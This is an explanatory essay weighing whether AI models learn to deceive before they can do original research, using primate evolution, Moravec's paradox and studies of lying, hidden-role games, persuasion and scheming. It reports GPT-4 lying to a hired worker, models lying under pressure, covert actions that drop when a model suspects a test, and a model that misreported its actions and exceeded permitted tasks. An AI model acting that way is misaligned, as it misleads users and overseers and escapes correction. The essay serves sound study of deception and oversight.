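A deceiver with a skill of 3 succeeds half the time against a detector with a skill of 3, about 88% of the time against one with a skill of 1, and about 5% of the time against one with a skill of 6. In a group of monkeys, the detectors' skill $v$ rises along with the deceivers' skill $s$ over the generations, so brains can keep growing while the success rate stays at a half. Final brain size reflects how long this competition lasted and how large a brain the animals could sustain.

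An AI model faces a different opponent, which may be a user who cannot check its answers or a team that reads its records, reruns its experiments and uses other models to look for inconsistencies. The ability it needs to deceive competently depends on which of these it faces. Developers can therefore delay competent deception by checking more thoroughly, while a model could deceive a careless developer long before it was as skilled as a chimpanzee is at deceiving other chimpanzees. We cannot predict from evidence about primates how carefully a model's developer will check it.

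Success at useful work depends less on an opponent than success at deception does. A working bridge design or program does not stop working because somebody is suspicious of it. Frontier research is partly competitive, since a discovery counts as new only if nobody has made it before, but rivals are not usually trying to make each other's experiments fail.

The forum post *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be when they first emerge?* applies a similar idea to AI models that scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden goals. It predicts that developers who catch a scheming model will withdraw it, train against the behaviour or show the model that scheming is not worthwhile, so scheming would appear at roughly the level of ability at which it succeeds. This explains when scheming would last, which may be later than when models can first attempt it. The argument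 also assumes that developers respond in one of these ways and that the response works. Training against detected cases might remove only the kinds of scheming developers can detect.

### Which came first on Earth

If AI models gain abilities in the order evolution produced them, they will probably be able to deceive before they can do original research. Monkeys mislead one another, and children lie before they start school, but only human adults with years of training do original research. Even demanding deception may therefore be much easier than frontier research.

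Yudkowsky gives the best reason to expect the order to carry over. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, an extinct human relative, and another ninety to reach the level of modern humans, because evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us. Engineers' progress could follow a different curve, but he thinks we should not assume so without a specific reason. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have. Since chimpanzees deceive, his reasoning implies that AI models will be able to deceive before they can do research.

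He also admits an exception, that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might still be outstanding at programming, as chess programs are outstanding at chess. The argument for early usefulness depends on this possibility that a model could be excellent at useful work and poor at everything a social primate finds natural. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes AI abilities as uneven in roughly this way. A person who is good at one task is usually good at similar ones, but an AI tool may do very well on some problems and fail on others much like them. This unevenness weakens any prediction based on the order in which abilities evolved in humans, including the prediction that deception comes first.

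Yudkowsky finds it "downright incredible" that people can invent computer science with brains "mostly adapted to modeling and outwitting other humans". If he is right about what those brains are for, research needed little further brain growth. That doesn't show that research is easy, with $E_r$ close to zero, because people with modern brains still needed language, writing, mathematics and thousands of years to accumulate knowledge before they could do research. Most of what research required came from culture, so brain size doesn't measure it. Similarly, the forum post *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that steady improvements in ancestral brains mattered little until culture allowed people to accumulate what they learned across generations. A model starts with much of that accumulated knowledge because developers train it on human writing.

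### Learning deception from text

The same writing records how people deceive one another. Novels describe what a liar wants, what the victim believes and how the lie is exposed, and court judgments and histories do much the same for real cases. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. To predict what a thief in a detective story will say when the inspector asks where he was, it helps to keep track of what the thief did, what the inspector already knows and what alibi the thief has already given. This doesn't require the model to have a rival, a body or anything to gain. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that language models absorb the statistical record of human social life, including its contracts, negotiations and conflicts, and that it is a mistake to read the deception and threats in recent reports as signs of a malign agent.

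A model that learns language well may also learn something about social reasoning. Worden (2021), in *A Theory of Language Learning*, proposes that primates evolved internal "scripts" for social situations and that language later took over the scripts and the machinery for learning them. In his view, language needs a theory of mind, and the meanings of sentences share much of their structure with the way a primate represents its companions. However, his proposal is about human brains, and a model could learn to produce the same sentences in a different way.

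The argument from text also has weaknesses. Reading about fraud does not make somebody a good fraudster. Undiscovered lies rarely appear in text as lies, so text over-represents deceptions that failed or came to light. It also seldom records what a liar did from moment to moment to keep a suspicious listener's trust. Research has a similar problem, since papers report finished results and leave out most of the dead ends. Erdil thinks the lack of plentiful, high-quality data is the main obstacle to automating the reasoning parts of research, though he expects developers to overcome it by paying people to produce data and by generating some artificially.

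Text therefore seems to make both abilities easier to learn, and it is unclear which one it helps more. A model can learn from a vast record of people's deceptions without the risks a young baboon takes. This weakens the argument, which depends on deception staying difficult.

### Moravec's paradox

The best support for expecting deception to emerge late is the history of AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. In his account, perception and movement draw on a billion years of experience built into the brain, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and only seems hard because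 we have not yet mastered it.

If Moravec was right, abilities that evolution worked on for a long time should come late in machines, and outwitting companions looks like one of them. The last common ancestor of living primates lived roughly 73 million years ago, so social skill could be hundreds of times older than abstract thought, though much younger than perception. The ability to do research would belong with abstract thought and so come early in machines.

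Erdil argues that an old ability should be hard for AI only if it also made a large difference to survival and reproduction for most of its history. Basic communication is old, but computers do it much better than people. He adds that AI systems should master an ability sooner if they can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. From these two principles, he expects AI to automate the abstract parts of research and much of software engineering before plumbing or surgery. He does not discuss deception, so the last two rows of the table apply his principles to it. The other rows give his own expectations.

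| Ability | Old and under strong selection? | Plentiful data? | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and movement | Yes | Much for images, little for movement | Late |
| Writing fluent language | No | Yes | Early |
| Software engineering | No | Yes | Early |
| Abstract reasoning in research | No | Less, but developers can create more | Early |
| Misleading someone face to face | Yes, if the Machiavellian hypothesis is true | Little | Late |
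| Misleading someone in writing | Partly, since writing is new but the social skill behind it is old | Yes | Uncertain, probably early |

According to the Machiavellian hypothesis, natural selection strongly favored outwitting companions. If the hypothesis is wrong, deception might be like basic communication, which is old but was never under much pressure to improve.

Moravec's paradox and the difficulty of lying can each be used to argue that AI will learn to deceive late, but the two arguments conflict. Moravec was explaining abilities that people find easy. Seeing a cat feels effortless because evolution has refined the ability so thoroughly, and Erdil suggests that a small gap between average and outstanding people is a sign of such refinement. Most adults can tell a believable lie and few can do original research, so by this test deception is the more refined ability. But the usual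 evidence that deception is demanding is that animals and people find it hard. Apes struggle to control their faces, and adults take longer to lie than to tell the truth. On Moravec's reasoning, such effort is a sign of a recent and poorly optimised ability, which machines should master early.

Moravec's paradox may not be reliable. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it, and that it seems true because AI researchers ignore most tasks. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people, and 25 are easy only for machines. Across all 100, difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. But if researchers overlook the tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting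 share prices, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

He also doubts that a machine can acquire abstract reasoning without the common sense that underlies it. Early reasoning programs worked in closed worlds such as chess but broke down outside them. If open-ended research requires common sense about what other people want and believe, a model could not be good at research without much of what it needs to deceive. Proving theorems may require little of this common sense, but research that involves interpreting a supervisor's instructions requires more.

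Computer vision is another reason for caution about using evolution to predict the order in which AI models gain abilities. Evolution worked on vision for hundreds of millions of years, and in 1988 Moravec was pessimistic about machine vision. Yet machines became much better at recognising objects around 2012 and 2013, when researchers trained neural networks on graphics chips, and according to Erdil, software matched people at outlining objects in photographs during the 2010s. With enough images and computing power, machines gained this old and heavily selected ability years before language models could help with open-ended research, which is a recent ability in evolutionary terms.

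Some evidence suggests that social skill was once a weak point for language models too. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) compared a language model with recordings of brain activity from people reading *Harry Potter*, and found that the two differed most on passages involving social and emotional content or physical common sense. Recordings from people listening to spoken stories gave similar results. Moravec would have expected a gap in both areas. But the study tested models that are now several generations old, and a model can process a passage differently from a brain and still understand it.

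Moravec's explanation applies best to abilities that writing records poorly. A person who lies face to face has to control their voice and expression and respond to a listener's doubt within a second, and few texts describe this in enough detail to learn from. A robot or a voice assistant might need some of these skills, but a model that writes code and reports needs almost none. Its overseers judge it mainly by documents, which are also what it learned from.

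## Which came first in AI models, deception or research ability

Researchers have tested language models for signs of deception and research ability for several years, so they no longer have to infer from evolution which came first. If deception is cognitively demanding, models should have become useful researchers while they were still poor deceivers. Otherwise, they should have become competent deceivers first, or at about the same time.

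Deception and research both vary widely in difficulty. Making one false statement to somebody who can't check it takes far less skill than misleading a team that reads a model's records for weeks. Solving a problem somebody else has set is easier than working out which problems are worth solving.

### False-belief stories

To plan what a victim will believe, a deceiver has to keep the victim's view of the world separate from its own. Researchers used written versions of the Sally-Anne task to test whether models could do this. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), Michal Kosinski found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2022, answered 93% of false-belief questions correctly, about as well as a nine-year-old. Under stricter controls, its successor GPT-4 performed like a child of six or seven. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that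 an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories for this work, so that models couldn't rely on memorised ones.

These results were fragile. In one standard story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the person could see the popcorn through a transparent bag. GPT-3.5 answered many of the original stories correctly but failed the altered versions, answering as if the person were still mistaken. A deceiver with this weakness would expect a lie to work on somebody who was looking at the evidence. The apes that learned which barriers were see-through seemed to do better, though a model trained only on text has no visual experience of transparent objects.

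Newer models still have a milder form of the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but simple changes to a test's format can still make them do worse. It also distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting in words what somebody believes) from functional theory of mind (acting on that prediction). A model might correctly state that a colleague thinks a file is lost, then write to the colleague as if they knew where it was. A deceiver needs the functional kind. Models also do worse at reasoning about beliefs about beliefs, which children seem to need to keep a lie going.

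Representing both a false version of events and the true one appears to be easy for models, though it is one of the things that might make deception harder than honest manoeuvring. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activity. The probes could recover both what the character believed and what was true. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) says it is contested whether models have theory of mind, partly because some researchers think the models exploit shortcuts in the wording. Heyes raised much the same objection to the ape experiments.

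### Lying under pressure

Models lied before they passed these tests reliably. In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, run by an outside group called the Alignment Research Center, GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired to try to get a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mention this case in *The MASK Benchmark* but wanted something more systematic than anecdotes, as Bernstein did for primates.

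They also wanted to separate lying from being wrong. They put each model in a situation where a false answer would be convenient, such as writing a press statement. They then asked it neutral questions about the same fact several times and treated its consistent answer as its belief. They counted the earlier statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Among ten well-known models, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2.

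Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more facts but had lower honesty scores. The rank correlation between computing power and honesty was about −0.6. This suggests that more capable models lie more, but part of the correlation may come from the scoring. Because a model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it, Ren and colleagues did not count such cases as lies. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they have a belief. If the smaller one has a belief in 60% of cases and the larger one in 90%, their lie rates will be 30% and 45%. Ren and colleagues thought that high honesty scores probably reflected developers' choices in design and later training.

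Whatever explains the trend, the benchmark measures a model's willingness to deceive, not its skill at deceiving. The prompt supplies the motive, and nobody questions the model after it lies. A model that passes on a convenient falsehood under these conditions does about as much as a two-year-old who denies having peeked at a toy.

### Hidden-role games

Games with secret roles require a player to keep a deception going while others look for it. *Four Bridges* (2026) recounts that models were already lying and accusing one another in Werewolf and similar games in 2023. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a game in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being found out. The crewmates complete tasks, and the players meet to discuss suspicions and vote someone out. The researchers gave 18 models the rules, with no examples of how to deceive, and ran 2,054 games.

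They rated each model separately as an impostor and as a crewmate, using the Elo system from chess. If an impostor's rating is $R_i$ and the crewmates' average rating is $R_c$, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_c-R_i)/400}}$$

An impostor with the same rating as the crewmates should win half the time, and one rated 200 points higher should win about 76% of the time. As in the arms race among monkeys, a high score depends on how good the crewmates are at detecting deception.

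Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had much higher ratings as impostors than the other models, but as crewmates they were no better than small and older models. In these games, at least, the more capable models were better at deceiving but not correspondingly better at detecting deception.

However, an impostor's rating counts every win, including those that depend more on well-timed kills than on a convincing story. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) gives some reason to suspect that the stories matter less. Across 1,100 games of *Among Us*, models playing impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers instead of outright lies. They became more evasive under social pressure, but this rarely improved their chances of winning. The players they had to fool were also models, so if models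 are poor at spotting lies, a model can earn a top rating without being able to fool an attentive person.

The rules of the game also tell an impostor to deceive, so a good impostor need not be inclined to mislead anyone outside it. *Four Bridges* tries to measure that inclination by giving one player private information about the game's surroundings and no deceptive role. Most such games also test only what players say. *Lies We Can See* (2026) lets models see and move around in a three-dimensional version of *Among Us*, so they can also deceive by what they do. Experiments of this kind could show whether deception through movement lags behind deception in writing, as Moravec's reasoning suggests.

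Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether an overseer could detect deception from a model's internal activity. They trained a probe on examples of a model pretending to be honest or dishonest, then applied it to the game. If given a random deceptive action and a random non-deceptive one, the probe would rank the deceptive one as more suspicious about 99% of the time. Since nearly all the deceivers were impostors, the probe may partly have detected which role the model was playing. Even so, developers can look for deception in a model's internal activity, which baboons can't do with each other. This could make competent deception harder for a model without making people any better at judging its words.

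### Persuading people who can't check

The best evidence about how models influence real people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Nearly 7,000 people had almost 19,000 text conversations with an AI model or a human persuader. In the main experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy question, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance, but the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than they did.

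The models' main advantage was speed. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and limiting the models cut the number of these claims from about 37 to 12.

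In another experiment, professional fundraisers and a model each tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the model gave about 21 pence more. In a follow-up, the effects had mostly faded. The models' effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

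Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion rather than deception, but they found that inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants also had almost no sense of when they were being misled. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with their belief that their partner had lied or made things up. A model would therefore not need an especially subtle understanding of strangers' minds to mislead them in a quarter of an hour. It could make many false claims quickly, in the way a drongo exploits listeners that cannot safely stop to check every alarm.

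Some of the models in these experiments, such as ChatGPT-4o, also came out long before the experiments were published, so the ability may have existed for a year or more before anybody measured it against experts.

### Misleading the people who check

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests that the company built with Apollo Research, a group that examines models for deception. The two organisations looked for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases and its o4-mini in 8.7%.

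OpenAI then trained versions of both models to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. The rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3% in tests that differed from the training. In separate conversations resembling ordinary use, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warned against comparing the two reductions directly because it measured them differently.

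The trained models were also more likely to reason that somebody was testing them. When the researchers removed such remarks from a model's written reasoning, it took more covert actions, and when they added them, it took fewer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear where a model sees no sign of a test. By 2025, models also had some of the knowledge that Carlsmith thought a schemer would need, since they could sometimes tell that they were in a test and this affected what they did. A chimpanzee that takes food only when its rival can't see is making a similar distinction, although a model may also behave differently in a test for innocent reasons.

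Even so, these models were not competent deceivers. The researchers could study their covert actions largely by reading the reasoning the models wrote before acting, which often revealed the deception. OpenAI acknowledged that its method relies on this reasoning being readable and honest. It also said that the most common failures in real use were simple, such as pretending to have finished a task.

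In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse on two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them, so the size of the change is unknown.

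Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles might also reward it for glossing over how it did so. The news reports don't give enough detail to tell whether that happened here, but if it did, the false reports would resemble a capuchin's false alarms more than a plan to mislead OpenAI. Other OpenAI agents got past technical restrictions on their access during the summer, but those incidents are weak evidence about deception because getting past a restriction doesn't require misleading anybody.

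Someone noticed the deception in each of these cases. A model that successfully misled its developers would not appear in any of these tests, just as the most skilful primate deceptions are missing from Whiten and Byrne's catalogue. The published evidence can show that models sometimes try to mislead their overseers and get caught, but it cannot rule out that they sometimes succeed.

### From set problems to open questions

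AI models have improved very quickly at research tasks with definite answers. One example is Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch used for testing, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in the first half of 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% (97.6% in the accompanying table, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out).

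The jump from 13% to 97.6% exaggerates the improvement, because Epoch corrected errors in the problems between the two scores. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency blog, the correction roughly doubled GPT-5.5's score, from about 35% to about 72.5%. Scores still rose substantially within each set, from 13% to 38% on the old problems and from 72.5% to 97.6% on the corrected ones.

OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, which might have helped its models. Epoch's results for GPT-5.4 Pro show no sign of this. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the rest, though the samples are small enough that the difference could be chance.

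Models have also become much better at the routine parts of empirical research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI system has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

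How much this speeds up research is less clear. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* discusses OpenAI's estimate that its agents do 3.1 workdays for each human workday. The figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace, since people still decide what needs doing. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had made its own research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. Both companies have an interest in how capable their models appear.

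An experiment by outside researchers gave less flattering results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work. They had spent months on the same questions and knew the answers weren't online.

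The agents did all the engineering without help, reviewing the literature, fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests that could not have shown whether they worked. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its approach after five. When their own automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A second run of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

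Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the reviews were far from borderline, and the agents' own automated reviewers never accepted the papers either. The result applies to models from mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with newer ones. Mathematics may be further ahead than experimental research. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems, which fits the idea that proving theorems needs less of the everyday judgement that other research depends on.

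The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment also had a reason to cheat, since their honest results were disappointing and they knew that reviewers would grade their work. Yet the researchers found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents started with exciting claims and gave them up when the evidence contradicted them. This is an exception to the impression from MASK that models lie whenever it is convenient, although it comes from only a few runs.

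### The two records side by side

The table combines both records. The dates are mostly those when researchers reported a result, so a model may have had the ability earlier.

| Date | Deception and related abilities | Research and related abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | GPT-3.5 passes false-belief stories but fails reworded ones. GPT-4 tries to mislead a hired worker. Models lie in Werewolf. | |
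| 2024 | Small models represent a character's false belief separately from the truth. | Systems reproduce published results about 20% of the time, reaching the top of the benchmark fifteen months later (Anthropic). |
| March–April 2025 | Ten well-known models lie in 27–63% of cases under pressure (Ren and colleagues). Reasoning models are the best impostors (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso). | |
| September 2025 | o3 and o4-mini take covert actions in 13% and 8.7% of cases, before extra training (OpenAI). | |
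| Autumn 2025 | | GPT-5 Pro solves 13% of FrontierMath Tier 4, old set (Epoch AI). |
| First half of 2026 | Models playing impostors mostly give evasive answers, which rarely help them win (Milkowski). Models persuade strangers better than elite debaters do (Hackenburg and colleagues). | GPT-5.4 Pro solves 38% of the old set (Epoch AI). GPT-5.5 solves 72.5% of the corrected set (Digital Applied). |
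| July–August 2026 | | Agents do the engineering for two research projects, but experts reject both papers (Kirgis and colleagues). |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, which reports its own actions less accurately than its predecessor (Rai). | GPT-6 Astra solves 97.6% of the corrected set (noze). OpenAI announces its research intern (OpenAI). |

Crude lying came well before research ability. GPT-4 had given a stranger a false excuse by 2023, when models could do little research without close human guidance. It is therefore a mistake to expect a useful model to be unable to lie. The argument that deception takes little cognitive ability is right about this kind of deception, which requires a goal, a listener who can't check and some knowledge of what people find believable.

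The case that deception is cognitively demanding rests on harder deceptions. Between 2025 and 2026, models became able to reproduce published work, run long series of experiments and solve very difficult mathematics problems. None of the tests described here shows a model misleading alert overseers over a long project without being caught. If this harder kind of deception has really lagged behind, then, as the argument predicts, there has already been a period in which models did much useful technical work but couldn't reliably deceive the people checking it. Its length is unknown, and a developer could not safely assume that a particular model was still in it.

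Open-ended research has lagged too, so deception on this scale could arrive before it, after it or at about the same time. The two abilities may depend on some of the same skills. Kirgis and colleagues' agents judged badly what experts would find convincing, and lost track of instructions during a week of work. An agent with those weaknesses would also struggle to invent a result that an expert would believe, or to keep its false account consistent for a week. Training that fixes these weaknesses in research may also make agents better at deception.

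### Why the scores don't settle the order

A score of 97.6% on a mathematics test measures how well a model can do mathematics, while a 13% rate of covert actions measures how often a model takes them, not how well it can deceive. When OpenAI's training reduced that rate from 13% to 0.4%, the model could have remained as able to deceive as before. Comparing the dates when the two numbers reached some level would therefore not show which ability came first.

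Developers also spend heavily on making models better at mathematics and programming, but train them not to deceive. Under the Machiavellian hypothesis, by contrast, natural selection rewarded primates for outwitting one another. A model that deceives clumsily in 2026 may do so because deception is hard or because nobody has trained it to deceive well. The hidden-role games come closer to a fair comparison because models play to win, but their opponents are other models.

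Models can reach the maximum score on a fixed set of mathematics problems, but their success at deception depends on the detector. The answer to when models became competent deceivers therefore depends on which overseers are meant.

Kirgis and colleagues' method could be adapted to compare the two abilities more directly. Researchers could give the same agent the same question, time and budget twice, asking it once to answer honestly and once to write a convincing paper with an invented result. Experts with access to the code and data, but not told which paper was which, would then decide whether to accept each one. Deception would have come first if invented papers began to pass before honest ones, and research ability if the reverse happened, at least with reviewers who check that carefully.
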